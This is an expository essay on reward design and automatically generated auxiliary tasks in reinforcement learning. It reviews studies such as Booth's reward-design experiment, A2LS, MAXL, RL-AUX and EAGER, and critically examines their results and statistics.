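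A reward that ranks a crash above staying parked can still produce a decent driver in a simulator, because arriving safely usually earns more reward than either. The fault matters when the car may not be able to arrive safely, for example in severe weather, when a careful person would stay at home. Knox and colleagues suspect that engineers had already tuned away any catastrophic loopholes. Trial and error still leaves faults like this one in place, perhaps because engineers see only what the agent does in the situations it meets, and a simulator in which the car is always supposed to drive doesn't test whether it should stay parked.

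### What experts write in an hour

Booth and colleagues studied how 30 people designed rewards for a task with a known right answer. Most were doctoral students, and all had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. Each had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, and the ten best results earned a bonus.

The task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should be not hungry for as many of them as possible. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can't eat while thirsty. At each step, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

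A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step would have been enough for any of the available algorithms, but 97% of the participants shaped the reward anyway. The researchers computed the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well on the task as the best policy for the simple reward. Of the 30 submitted rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners, so 53% of the participants had encoded the task wrongly. The first 12 participants had struggled on a six-by-six grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a four-by-four grid, where 10 succeeded in the opposite-corner layout.

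The main cause was that participants graded each state by how good it seemed and forgot that rewards add up. Of the participants, 83% reasoned in this way at some point, while only 30% mentioned accumulation. One participant chose these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −1 | 0.3 |
| **Not hungry** | −0.35 | 1 |

These reward values discourage the agent from travelling between food and water. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the greatest distance on the smaller grid. An agent at the food can eat for about ten steps before it becomes thirsty, which earns about 10. It then loses 9 walking back hungry and thirsty, for a gain of about 1 over nineteen steps. An agent that spends those nineteen steps drinking earns 5.7. The best policy under this reward is therefore to stay at the water forever and never eat.

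Most engineers work on a reward for longer than an hour. The layout also changed at random each time a participant trained an agent, so some participants may never have seen the hardest version. Still, the world was tiny and the reward had only four numbers. A real driving reward has more terms, and nobody can check it by computing its best policy.

The study also examined overfitting, in which an engineer tunes a reward so closely to one algorithm that it works poorly with others. Among 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One discarded reward led to about 138,000 steps without hunger over all of training. The participant's final choice, with much larger numbers in broadly similar proportions, led to about 1,000 with the same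 algorithm. However, this criterion for overfitting is easy to meet, since a lead of 2% of the training steps with any one of the three algorithms was enough.

Computational experiments provide firmer evidence. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by performance on the task. The rankings under discount factors of γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Many of these rewards were arbitrary combinations of numbers, and chance differences among poor ones may have lowered the figure. But 107 rewards the participants wrote gave similar results. The rankings of these rewards had correlations from −0.08 to 0.25 between pairs of learning algorithms.

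This complicates any comparison between engineers and machines. If a generated reward beats a hand-written one when tested with a single algorithm, it may describe the task better or just suit that algorithm. A benchmark's reference reward may have the same advantage if an engineer tuned it on the algorithm used in the test.

### How precise the weights have to be

Even with the right terms, choosing the weights can be hard. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners the eight terms of the reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated task of landing a craft between two flags. All 11 had a master's degree or doctorate and used reinforcement learning in their work. They tuned the weights to match an expert's choices within 15 pairs of recorded landings, but did not train any agents, to keep the sessions short. The researchers later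 trained agents on each final reward and counted how often the agents touched down on the landing pad.

Five participants saw only the return that their weights gave to each recorded landing. They adjusted the weights about 50 times on average, and their agents landed on the pad in 20% of tests. The standard error was also 20 percentage points, which with five people means that one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. Six others also saw a score for how well their weights agreed with the expert's choices, and their agents succeeded in 63% of tests (p = 0.042), though they still made about 44 adjustments. The groups are too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but unaided tuning clearly failed for most who tried it.

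Other tasks are less sensitive to how the reward terms are weighted. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) studied simulated human arms performing tasks such as tracking a target. When there was no penalty for effort, changing the weight on distance to the target by a factor of a thousand hardly changed the arm's behaviour, but too large an effort penalty made the arm fail its task. Smaller bonuses worked better in the tracking task, probably because the arm could collect them repeatedly. The researchers concluded that a fairly wide range of weights works if designers follow some basic principles.

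The difference probably depends on whether the terms compete. Without an effort penalty, little in the arm's reward favors anything except approaching the target, whatever the weight. Lunar Lander combines eight terms whose standard weights differ greatly in scale, so equal weights work badly. Similar problems arise outside robotics. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for work such as writing and repairing code, lists common failures that include unstable ways of combining rewards, sparse rewards, and measures that depart from the intended goal.

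### What engineers contribute

Hand-designed rewards have nevertheless produced some of the field's best agents, including GT Sophy, which beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* observes that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used simple, direct reward shaping that is not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. Such rewards can therefore work well, especially when a team has time to test them and can see the behaviour that matters.

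Engineers also know things that a task's code and score may leave out. Someone who has ridden in a car knows that passengers dislike sudden braking, even if the score counts only arrivals and collisions. Knox and colleagues list other people with an interest in how a car drives, including pedestrians, cyclists, local residents and regulators. Weighing their interests is partly a decision about values, which more training runs cannot settle. Some partly automatic methods also use such knowledge. In ELLA, for example, an expert chooses the subgoals.

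Readable terms make faults easier to trace. One of the driving papers reports that its trained cars did not follow the best racing line, and attributes this to a reward that explicitly favoured the centre of the track. Anyone with the formula can also compare the rewards for a crash and a parked car by hand. If a neural network computed the reward, the same check would require running examples through it, and a bad result would not show which part to change.

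An engineer who writes a reward by hand can also be asked to explain it. Knox and colleagues closely studied ten papers on driving, and only one fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an attempt. The other nine should have reported these in full, but their authors supplied the missing details when asked and could explain how the rewards had come about.

Shi and Knox propose a more orderly process that keeps these advantages. The designer lists the objectives and asks why each one matters until only basic ones remain. For example, avoiding traffic and avoiding roadworks are both ways to save time, which the reward can measure as the trip's duration in seconds. A diagram of causes and effects then helps the designer choose a small set of measurements without counting the same outcome twice.

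To set the weights, a person chooses between pairs of hypothetical trips, such as a fast, expensive one and a slow, cheap one. Each answer rules out some combinations of weights, and the method picks the next pair so that the answer will rule out roughly half of the remaining combinations. Ten answers would leave about a thousandth of the original range. The method assumes that a weighted sum can express the person's preferences and that someone can work out the causal links. It removes much of the guesswork in setting the weights, but people still choose the objectives, the measurements and the trade-offs for every new task.

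## Auxiliary tasks found by search

A search procedure can make some of these choices by generating many candidate auxiliary tasks and keeping the ones that seem to help. People often can't tell in advance which tasks will be useful, so it is hard to avoid trying them out. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that no theory guarantees that an auxiliary task benefits the main objective. Researchers have generated candidates by drawing random subgoals, by recombining the parts of existing auxiliary losses, and by training a second network to invent labels.

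### Random subgoals

Rafiee and colleagues generate tasks by pure chance and put the effort into testing them. Their program picks a random place in the environment, and the auxiliary task is to learn the shortest route there. The agent still acts on the main task, and its network learns from the same experience how it could have reached the subgoal. The procedure, called generate-and-test, works as follows:

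1. The program draws several random subgoals and divides the network's features among the main task and the auxiliary tasks.
2. At every step, the network trains on all the tasks. Each task can use every feature, but only the task that owns a feature can change it.
3. The program updates a utility score for each feature. The utility of an auxiliary task is the sum of the scores of its features.
4. At regular intervals, the program discards the tasks with the lowest utility, sparing any below a minimum age. It draws new subgoals to replace them and resets the features that the discarded tasks owned.

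The minimum age protects new tasks, whose features have not had time to become useful. In the grid worlds, the researchers used eight auxiliary tasks and replaced two every 1,000 steps.

Giving each feature a single owner makes it possible to say which task produced it. The utility of feature k then depends on how much the main task relies on it:

u_k ← (1 − τ) u_k + τ |f_k| Σ_a |w_ka|

Here f_k is the feature's current value, and w_ka is its weight in the main task's estimate of the return from action a. The formula keeps a running average, and τ sets how quickly old values fade. Suppose a feature has the value 0.8 and its weights for the four moves in a grid world are 0.5, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.4. The absolute weights add up to 1.2, so the current utility is 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96. If the running average was 0.60 and τ is 0.1, it rises to 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.96 = 0.636. A feature with a value of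 0.9 but absolute weights that add up to only 0.06 has a current utility of 0.054, and a task with only such features will soon be discarded.

This score measures how much the main task uses a feature, which can differ from how much the feature helps. Two nearly identical features with weights of 2 and −2 would both get high scores even though their contributions cancel out.

To test the score, the researchers wrote some good and bad tasks by hand. In a grid world of four connected rooms, the good subgoals were in the hallways between the rooms and the bad ones were in the corners. The hallway tasks sped up learning and received higher utility than the corner tasks, which slowed it down. With three hallway tasks, only a quarter of the features belonged to the main task, yet the agent still learned faster than without auxiliary tasks. Corner tasks also take up part of the network but provide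 little benefit, so some of the harm may come from lost capacity.

Agents using the full procedure learned faster than agents without auxiliary tasks in all three test environments, with 30 runs each. They also did better than agents given a fixed set of random subgoals. But even the fixed random subgoals helped in every environment, so some of the benefit did not depend on selection. The surviving subgoals were mostly close to the goal in the grid worlds and in central areas of the pinball maze. New agents given tasks from this pool also learned faster than agents without auxiliary tasks.

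It is less clear whether the procedure beats a good human design. In the abstract of the 2022 version, Rafiee and colleagues claimed that it significantly outperformed random tasks, hand-designed tasks and learning without auxiliary tasks. In the revised version, they left hand-designed tasks out of the abstract and acknowledged that generate-and-test learned more slowly than the hallway tasks. In the new experiments, they made the agent's moves partly random, gave the compared networks equal numbers of parameters, and tuned the step size (how far each update moves the weights) for every method.

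The equal parameter counts may have mattered. The original four-rooms test compared eight generated tasks with three hallway tasks, and each extra task added about 200 weights to a small network. The original step sizes are unlikely to explain the claim, because generate-and-test used the step size that the researchers had tuned for the good hand-designed tasks. But the claim was already doubtful in 2022. The written results of that version report improvements only over no auxiliary tasks and fixed random ones, not over the hallway tasks, and the "hand-designed" tasks included the corners, which were deliberately bad. It is safer to conclude that the search found useful tasks without information about where the hallways were, but that tasks designed by someone who understood the map worked better.

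### A search through 7.5 × 10²⁰ losses

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Automated Auxiliary Loss Search*, observed that many hand-made auxiliary losses share a structure. Each trains the network to predict some elements of a short sequence of states, actions and rewards from other elements. For example, the network might predict the next state or the reward from the current state and action. Their method, A2LS, searches over all such combinations of inputs and targets.

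The longest sequence in the search has eleven time steps, each with a state, an action and a reward, for a total of 33 elements. Each element can be an input, a target, both or neither, which gives 2⁶⁶ combinations, or about 7.4 × 10¹⁹. Shorter sequences add less than 2%, and a choice of ten measures of prediction error brings the total to about 7.5 × 10²⁰. After preliminary tests, the researchers kept only the mean squared error, which reduced the space to a tenth of that size.

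An evolutionary algorithm searches this space. It starts with 100 candidate losses and trains one agent with each. It ranks the candidates by the agent's average score at five points during training, which favours fast learning as well as a good final result. The best 25 become the parents of the next 100. Half of the new candidates are copies with small random changes, on average one element added or removed. A fifth combine two parents, a tenth use a longer or shorter sequence, and the remaining fifth are random. A check rejects losses that couldn't train the features, such as those with no state among their inputs.

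The search used three simulated control tasks with camera images as input and had a budget of 16,000 GPU hours per task. The total of 48,000 hours equals about five and a half years on a single GPU. Each candidate got only one training run per task, so a mediocre loss could advance because of a lucky run. To reduce this risk, the researchers retrained the top five candidates from the fifth generation of one search on all three tasks and chose the best, which they named A2-winner. By that generation, the search had tried about 500 losses, a tiny fraction of the search space.

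A2-winner gives the network one state and three successive actions. The network has to predict the next two states and two rewards, one of them from the step before the given state. An engineer would probably not have thought of this combination, although anyone can read what the network has to predict.

The table compares agents trained with A2-winner and with CURL, a hand-designed loss that teaches the network to match two differently cropped copies of the same image. Scores run up to 1,000, and each entry gives the mean and standard deviation. He and colleagues took the CURL results from an earlier publication.

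| Task | CURL, 100,000 steps | A2-winner, 100,000 steps | CURL, 500,000 steps | A2-winner, 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah-Run (used in search) | 299 ± 48 | 449 ± 34 | 518 ± 28 | 613 ± 39 |
| Reacher-Easy (used in search) | 538 ± 223 | 778 ± 164 | 929 ± 44 | 938 ± 46 |
| Walker-Walk (used in search) | 403 ± 24 | 510 ± 151 | 902 ± 43 | 917 ± 18 |
| Finger-Spin | 767 ± 56 | 872 ± 27 | 926 ± 45 | 983 ± 4 |
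| Cartpole-Swingup | 582 ± 146 | 815 ± 66 | 841 ± 45 | 864 ± 19 |
| Ball in cup-Catch | 769 ± 43 | 862 ± 167 | 959 ± 27 | 970 ± 8 |

Averaged over the six tasks, A2-winner scored 28% higher than CURL after 100,000 steps but only 4% higher after 500,000, so the search mainly made learning faster. After 500,000 steps, a standard agent without an auxiliary loss averaged about 219, compared with 846 for CURL and 881 for A2-winner. Some of CURL's gain over the standard agent may come from other differences between them, such as image cropping, but the automatic search added much less than CURL's hand-made loss had.

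The loss also worked on tasks outside the search that selected it. On 26 Atari games, agents trained with A2-winner reached a mean of 57% of human performance, compared with 38% for CURL. The medians were 32% and 18%. On 18 control tasks where the agent receives positions and speeds instead of images, A2-winner beat every baseline on 12. A new search on tasks of this kind took another 5,000 GPU hours and produced a loss that did so on 16. A team with a new problem can therefore reuse an existing loss without a new search, or run one to get a somewhat better loss.

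With the record of all the candidates, He and colleagues could also check some familiar human ideas. When the input was positions and speeds, losses that included reward prediction scored lower on average in all three tasks used for that search, by 11 to 114 points. Inferring the action from two successive states had a similar effect, while predicting the next state usually helped. The losses being averaged differ in many other respects, so these results don't isolate the effect of each idea. Still, the researchers had favoured reward prediction when they chose the starting population for the image search, which shows how uncertain an expert's prior judgement can be.

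AANG, which Dery and colleagues published in 2023, similarly arranges the parts of existing objectives in one taxonomy and searches over their combinations.

### A network that invents labels

In image classification, an auxiliary task can be to predict extra labels. A network trained to recognise dogs may learn better features if it also has to distinguish Labradors from poodles, but someone must label the breeds. In *Self-Supervised Generalisation with Meta Auxiliary Learning*, Liu, Davison and Johns (2019) proposed MAXL, a method that trains a second network to generate the finer labels.

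The main network learns the real classes and the invented labels together. The label network has no correct answers to learn from, so its training depends on whether its labels help. If θ stands for the weights of the main network and α for the step size, one training step gives new weights

θ⁺ = θ − α ∇(L_main + L_aux)

The symbol ∇ stands for the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The label network then changes its labels in whatever direction would have made L_main lower at θ⁺. Suppose the main loss is 2.00 before the step and would fall to 1.95 if a certain photograph had label A, or to 1.92 if it had label B. The label network shifts towards B. MAXL calculates how a slight change in the label would have changed the result of the step, rather than trying both labels. This requires the slope of a slope, so the method needs a lot of computation. Researchers call this approach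 bi-level optimisation because one learning process runs inside another.

Without further constraints, the label network tends to give every image the same label, and the auxiliary task becomes useless. Liu and colleagues prevent this with an extra term that is lowest when the labels are evenly spread over a batch of images:

H = Σ_k p_k log p_k

In this formula, p_k is the share of label k. If all the images have the same label, H is 0. If two labels each cover half of them, H is about −0.69. Training minimises H, with a weight of 0.2 that the researchers chose by experiment.

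MAXL also uses a hierarchy fixed in advance, so that each real class has its own set of finer labels, such as five for "dog" and five others for "cat". Without this restriction, MAXL did about as well as a network with no auxiliary task. According to the MAXL paper, setting the hierarchy needs no knowledge of the images, since several numbers of labels per class worked.

The improvements were mostly small. On six image datasets, with three runs each, the best hierarchy raised accuracy by 0.14 points (handwritten digits) to 2.24 points (frames from videos of human actions). In Liu and colleagues' results for handwritten digits, one hierarchy tied with ordinary training and another did marginally worse, although they write that MAXL beat ordinary training with every hierarchy they tried. On CIFAR-100, the only dataset for which they had finer labels made by people, MAXL did about as well as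 training with those labels.

People could interpret only some of the invented labels. Among the handwritten nines, two labels seemed to depend on the direction of the tail, but the images in most groups had nothing obvious in common. Training the label network again produced different groups. An engineer who reads A2-winner can at least see what the network has to predict, but reading MAXL's labels usually doesn't reveal why they help.

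### Reinforcement learning as the label maker

Goldfeder, So and Lipson (2025), in *Generating Auxiliary Tasks with Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the slope-of-a-slope calculation with trial and error. In their method, RL-AUX, an agent looks at one image at a time and chooses a label for it. After 100 images, the main network trains on the batch, and the agent receives a reward based on how well the main network then classifies 256 other training images. After each round of the agent's training, the program restores the main network to its earlier state, then trains it properly with the agent's current labels.

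RL-AUX borrows MAXL's hierarchy and its term against identical labels. The printed reward formula gives this term the sign that would encourage identical labels. This is probably a misprint, since the text describes the opposite purpose, but it shows that a single sign error in a hand-written term could reward the opposite of what was intended.

The main test used CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 broader groups. Beavers and dolphins, for example, are both in the aquatic mammals group. The network has to name the group, and the human labels are the original classes.

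| Auxiliary labels | Accuracy on the 20 groups |
|---|---|
| None | 71.86% |
| Made by people | 75.53% |
| MAXL | 75.98% |
| RL-AUX | 76.19% |
| RL-AUX with a learned weight for each image | 80.9% |
| MAXL with a learned weight for each image | 81.3% |

Auxiliary labels from humans raised accuracy by 3.7 points, and replacing them with RL-AUX's labels added another 0.7. About 85% of the total improvement therefore came from having any reasonable auxiliary task. RL-AUX beat MAXL by only 0.2 points.

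Goldfeder and colleagues report neither the number of runs nor the spread between them. With the dataset's 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 76% has a sampling error of about 0.4 points, and differences between training runs add to this. Liu and colleagues found a spread of up to about 0.2 points between runs on other image datasets. The published figures therefore can't establish whether the 0.7-point advantage over human labels is real. The comparison also doesn't involve an auxiliary task that an engineer designed to help a network recognise the 20 groups, because the people who made the human labels were naming what was in the pictures.

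Matching the human labels is already useful, because the automatic methods don't require anyone to label 60,000 images. The whole RL-AUX project took 800 to 900 GPU hours.

### Interference and the weight of a task

The larger improvement in the table, about five points, came from learning how much weight to give each image's auxiliary label. This probably helped by reducing interference, which occurs when an auxiliary task changes shared features in ways that don't help the main task.

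Suppose the main loss would raise one network parameter by 1 unit, and the auxiliary loss would lower it by 0.5. If the auxiliary loss has weight λ, the combined change is 1 − 0.5λ. At λ = 1, the parameter moves in the right direction at half speed. At λ = 2 it stops moving, and at λ = 3 it moves in the wrong direction. The same auxiliary task can therefore help or harm depending on λ, and can help at one stage of training and interfere at another.

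A common measure of interference between two tasks is the cosine similarity of the changes they would make to all their shared weights. It is 1 if the changes are in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are directly opposed. Liu and colleagues suggest that a useful auxiliary task should lie between 0 and 1, since a task at exactly 1 adds nothing new. In their experiments, the similarity for human labels peaked early in training and then fell considerably, while for MAXL it stayed high. They acknowledge that the best value is unknown.

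Auxiliary tasks can also interfere with each other. Rafiee and colleagues cite earlier work in which random tasks interfered enough to reduce performance. Their rule that each feature has one owner prevents conflicts over a feature but leaves fewer features for the main task.

Goldfeder and colleagues found that when all images shared one weight, accuracy depended noticeably on its value. They therefore let the label maker also set a weight between 1/32 and 32 for each image. This helped both RL-AUX and MAXL, although the improvements on two other datasets were smaller. They did not report a test of human labels with learned weights. If human labels also reached about 81% this way, the invented labels would have contributed almost nothing beyond saving labelling work.

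Learned weights can help with shaping rewards too. *Reward Training Wheels* (2025) describes a "teacher" program that adjusts the weights of a robot's auxiliary rewards during training. In tests on driving through confined spaces and over rough ground, this method did better than expert-designed rewards. People still chose the auxiliary rewards, and the paper leaves the discovery of new ones to future work.

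### Learned update rules

The more ambitious successors let a machine design much more of the learning process. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Google DeepMind in which agents make extra predictions that have no meaning at the start. A separate meta-network sets the loss for both these predictions and the policy. Many agents train in different environments with the same meta-network, which the system adjusts in whatever direction would have made the agents perform better. In effect, the search designs the auxiliary tasks and the main learning rule together.

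Oh and colleagues report that the resulting rule, DiscoRL, matches or beats the best existing methods on several benchmarks, including environments not used to discover it. It improved when they added more, and more varied, environments. Some of the predictions anticipated large rewards or changes in how random the agent's choices would be. People can therefore learn something about what the predictions mean, but only by analysing them after training.

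It is still hard to say which kind of search works best. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a severe lack of comparisons between methods such as evolution and code written by language models, and set out to provide one in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*

### What people supply and what the score can miss

With the automatic methods, nobody has to choose each auxiliary task, but people still decide what kinds of task a search can find and what counts as success.

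| Method | What the machine chooses | What decides whether it helped | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate-and-test | The subgoals | How strongly the main task uses the features | The form of the task, the utility formula, the replacement schedule |
| A2LS | Which elements to predict from which others | The agent's score during training | The search space, favoured patterns in the starting population, the training environments |
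| MAXL | A finer label for each image | The main loss on training images | The real labels, the hierarchy, the term against identical labels |
| RL-AUX | A finer label for each image | The main loss on other training images | The same as for MAXL |

Most of this work can be reused on new problems, but someone has to supply the reward or the real labels for each one. None of these methods can check whether the reward or labels express what people want.

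Since these tasks don't change the reward the agent acts on, a bad one usually only slows learning or weakens the features, as the corner subgoals did. Comparing the main score with that of an agent trained without the task will normally reveal the harm. A2LS makes this kind of comparison for every candidate. Generate-and-test relies on its utility formula during the run, so it could keep a task that the main network uses heavily but would perform better without. Only a separate training run would reveal that loss.

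If the main score leaves out something important, these methods may also remove features that people would want the system to have. Suppose a warehouse robot earns a reward for each crate it stacks and no penalty for passing too close to workers. One random auxiliary task might produce a feature that detects people nearby. Since that feature would do little to predict the robot's reward, its weights would stay small, and generate-and-test would eventually discard the task and reset the feature. The robot's score would not fall, and might even rise as a more useful task replaced the discarded one.

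## Shaping rewards generated from an instruction, and the claim that no engineer is needed

Intermediate goals could also come from an instruction in words. "Put the red ball next to the blue box" names the objects in the robot's task, so a program could derive auxiliary objectives from the sentence. Carta and colleagues built EAGER on this idea. They claim that it "does not require engineer intervention to design the auxiliary objectives", and they describe their work in enough detail for a reader to check.

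### Turning an instruction into questions

The idea comes from research on automatic summaries. A program can judge a summary without a human-written reference by turning the original text into questions and checking how many the summary answers. EAGER treats the instruction as the original text and the record of what the agent has done as the summary.

At the start of each attempt, a simple program hides one noun or adjective of the instruction at a time. The ball and the box give four questions:

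- Put the ____ ball next to the blue box.
- Put the red ____ next to the blue box.
- Put the red ball next to the ____ box.
- Put the red ball next to the blue ____.

At every step, a question-answering neural network receives each open question and everything the agent has seen and done so far. It outputs a probability for each possible answer, including "no answer" for a question the attempt has not yet settled. If the most probable answer is the hidden word, the agent receives a reward of λ times that answer's probability, where λ is a fixed scale. The program then removes the question so the agent can't earn the same reward twice.

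If the agent picks up the red ball and the model gives "red" a probability of 0.8, the agent receives 0.8λ, and three questions are left unanswered. Carta and colleagues weight the reward by the model's confidence because they expect roundabout attempts to be harder to interpret than direct ones, and so to receive less reward.

The model learns from successful demonstrations by a scripted solver that comes with BabyAI, the simulated grid world. The solver produces 7,500 demonstrations for each of four kinds of task: opening doors, picking up objects, putting one object next to another, and doing two such tasks in sequence. To teach the model when to output "no answer", the researchers pair some demonstrations with questions from other instructions. For example, if the agent put a red box next to a blue ball, a question asking which red object it put next to a blue key has no answer.

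### How ELLA uses experts

Carta and colleagues present EAGER as an improvement on *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021), an earlier method for the same grid world. ELLA also rewards an agent for completing parts of an instruction, but an expert first chooses a family of simple instructions that should help. The family is "go to" some object when the task is to place one object next to another, and "pick up" some object when the task is to unlock a door.

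One classifier recognises from a single observation that the agent has completed a simple instruction. A second classifier learns which simple instructions matter for the task, and starts by treating them all as relevant. Whenever the agent succeeds, the system records which simple instructions it completed on the way. After repeated successes at the same task, the system keeps only the instructions that the agent completed every time. If the agent visited the red ball and a grey key in one successful attempt, and the red ball and a green box in another, only "go to the red ball" remains.

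The expert's choice reflects knowledge about the task. An agent that has to open a locked green door needs a green key, which the instruction doesn't mention. An expert who knows this will choose the "pick up" family, so the agent earns a reward for finding the key. The choice can also fail to help. ELLA brought no improvement on a mixed set of tasks that mostly required little more than going to an object, because the "go to" subgoals were about as hard to reach as the tasks themselves.

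### Taking the bonus back after a success

Both methods use the same rule to stop bonuses from changing which policy is best. When an attempt succeeds at step N, the program deducts all the bonuses from the final reward:

r'_N = r_N − Σ γ^(t−N) r'_t

Here r_N is the task reward, and the sum covers every step t at which the agent received a bonus r'_t. As with PBIM's correction for curiosity bonuses, the deduction grows with the delay so that it cancels the bonus after discounting. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 at step 10 leads to a deduction of 0.99⁻³⁰, or about 1.35, at step 40. A successful attempt therefore has the same return as it would with the task reward alone.

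After a failure, the agent keeps its bonuses. Mirchandani and colleagues point out that cancelling them there too would also preserve the best policies, but every failed attempt would then return zero, and the agent could lose much of the guidance. (The published pseudocode for EAGER makes the deduction at the end of every attempt, while the text restricts it to successes. The text is probably right, since the limit on λ below would otherwise serve no purpose.)

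If failures keep their bonuses, a failure with many bonuses must never be worth more than a success. With k questions, a failed attempt can earn at most λk. The least valuable success comes at the last permitted step, H, and is worth γ^H r_H. Comparing the two gives the limit

λ < γ^H r_H / k

In BabyAI, the reward for success at step t is 1 − 0.9t/H. Both groups of researchers multiply this by 20, so a success at the last step earns 2. With γ = 0.99, H = 128 and k = 4, the limit is 0.276 × 2 / 4, or about 0.14.

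The EAGER experiments used much larger values. Carta and colleagues assumed that a trained agent would finish within N steps even in the worst case, and computed λ from N instead of H. The last column of the table shows the values that the strict formula gives for the same tasks. "Local" tasks take place in one room and "Medium" tasks in two.

| Task | Questions (k) | Time limit (H) | Assumed worst case (N) | λ used | Strict limit on λ |
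|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PutNextTo-Local | 4 | 128 | 40 | 2.4 | 0.14 |
| PutNextTo-Medium | 4 | 256 | 80 | 1.6 | 0.038 |
| Unlock-Medium | 2 | 128 | 40 | 4.8 | 0.28 |
| Sequence-Medium | 9 | 512 | 185 | 0.23 | 0.0013 |

The values in use are 17 to about 180 times the strict limit. Mirchandani and colleagues recommend the same kind of relaxation, because a tiny bonus gives the agent little to learn from. The looser limit is reasonable for an agent that finishes within N steps, but an agent in training often doesn't.

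Suppose an agent in PutNextTo-Local earns the full 2.4 each for "red" and "ball" at step 20, and could complete the task at step 90. The task reward would then be about 7.3, but the deduction would be 2 × 2.4 × 0.99⁻⁷⁰, or about 9.7. Putting the ball down would give the agent a net reward of about −2.4, so it earns more by holding the ball until time runs out. With λ = 0.14, the deduction would be only about 0.6, and the net reward for finishing would be positive.

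The proof has another gap, which matters more when λ is large. It compares attempts that solve the task with attempts that don't, as though the agent could choose between them. But an agent that sees only part of a room can't be sure of finding the ball in time. Suppose success is worth 10. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and earns no bonuses when it fails is worth 9. A policy that succeeds 80% of the time but collects bonuses worth 6 in each failure is worth 8 + 1.2 = 9.2, so shaping favours the worse policy. Under the strict limit, bonuses in a failed attempt could be worth at most 0.55, and the worse policy would be worth at most 8.11.

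An experiment on PutNextTo-Local shows that the deduction is necessary. Without it, the agent learned faster because it received more reward along the way, but it then got stuck at a worse policy. Carta and colleagues attribute the worse policy to the continuing influence of the bonus. They tested this on only one task, but the theory of policy invariance would predict this result for a bonus that is never deducted.

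### Results on the grid world

Carta and colleagues compared EAGER with ELLA, with a curiosity bonus called RIDE, and with the same learning algorithm without shaping. They trained four agents per method on each of the four tasks in the table. EAGER learned about as fast as ELLA or faster on most of the tasks.

The sequence task was the hardest. It has more than 1.5 million instructions, each joining two tasks with "before" or "after". ELLA was ahead at first, because EAGER's question-answering model too often output "no answer" for a new agent's clumsy attempts. EAGER pulled clearly ahead only after about 650 million steps, when the agent began to succeed at instructions that involved placing objects. Neither method rewards the agent for doing the two tasks in the right order, so the agent has to learn the order from the task reward. EAGER doesn't reward order because its program hides only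 nouns and adjectives, never "before" or "after".

For unlocking a door, the final average reward was 0.890 with EAGER, 0.877 with ELLA, 0.876 with RIDE and 0.875 without shaping. The reward falls with every step the agent takes, so if every attempt succeeded, agents trained with EAGER took about 15.6 of the 128 steps allowed, and the others took between 17.5 and 18. That is an improvement of about two steps, but agents trained without shaping had evidently learned the task too.

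Carta and colleagues report a p-value of 1.9 × 10⁻³¹ for the difference between EAGER and ELLA on this task. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good on average, and one this small is hard to reconcile with four agents per method. They give standard deviations of 0.011 for EAGER and 0.0006 for ELLA. If these describe the spread across the four agents, the same test gives a p-value of about 0.09, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Getting 10⁻³¹ from these means and deviations would take well over a hundred independent values per method.

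The EAGER paper doesn't state what values went into the test. They may have been many points on the learning curves, or many attempts by the same four agents. Such values reliably show how those four agents differed, but are much less informative about whether another four would differ in the same way. EAGER may well be better at unlocking doors, but four runs are weak evidence for it.

There is better evidence that EAGER can tolerate an imperfect question-answering model. In PutNextTo-Local, agents learned about equally fast with any model that had scored above 56% on test questions before the agents' training began. The model answered 67% of questions correctly on instructions it had not seen in training, compared with 74% on familiar ones. Both the "no answer" option and the weighting by confidence helped agents learn faster.

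EAGER also needs fewer demonstrations than direct imitation. When the researchers trained an agent to imitate the same demonstrations, it never completed PutNextTo-Local, a task for which Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues had needed at least 244,000 demonstrations. A method for learning policies from recorded data also failed completely. Learning to recognise that an agent has picked up the red ball is apparently much easier than learning to pick it up.

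### What people supplied

Carta and colleagues include a table of the human contributions to each method. EAGER requires one, determining which words are nouns or adjectives, and ELLA requires two, choosing the class of subgoals and setting their reward. As they point out, standard language software can find nouns and adjectives, but someone still had to decide that those are the words to hide. The choice suits BabyAI, where most instructions depend on colours and objects. Given "carry the tray slowly", the same rule would produce a question about the tray and none about the speed.

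The table also lists the number of demonstrations, 7,500 per task for EAGER and 15,000 for ELLA. This comparison makes EAGER's data requirements look smaller than they are. In the one task where Mirchandani and colleagues varied the amount of data for ELLA, 2,000 examples worked as well as 15,000, and results declined only at 500. ELLA's examples are also simpler. Each is a single observation in which the agent has or hasn't completed something like "go to the red ball". EAGER needs complete successful attempts at harder tasks, including the placing and sequence tasks that the agent is supposed to learn.

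In BabyAI these demonstrations took almost no effort to produce, because an engineer had already written a program that solves the tasks. Such a program has to break each task into steps, so the demonstrations contain the kind of knowledge that EAGER is supposed to do without. Nobody has such a program for a robot in a real kitchen, so people would probably have to provide the demonstrations themselves.

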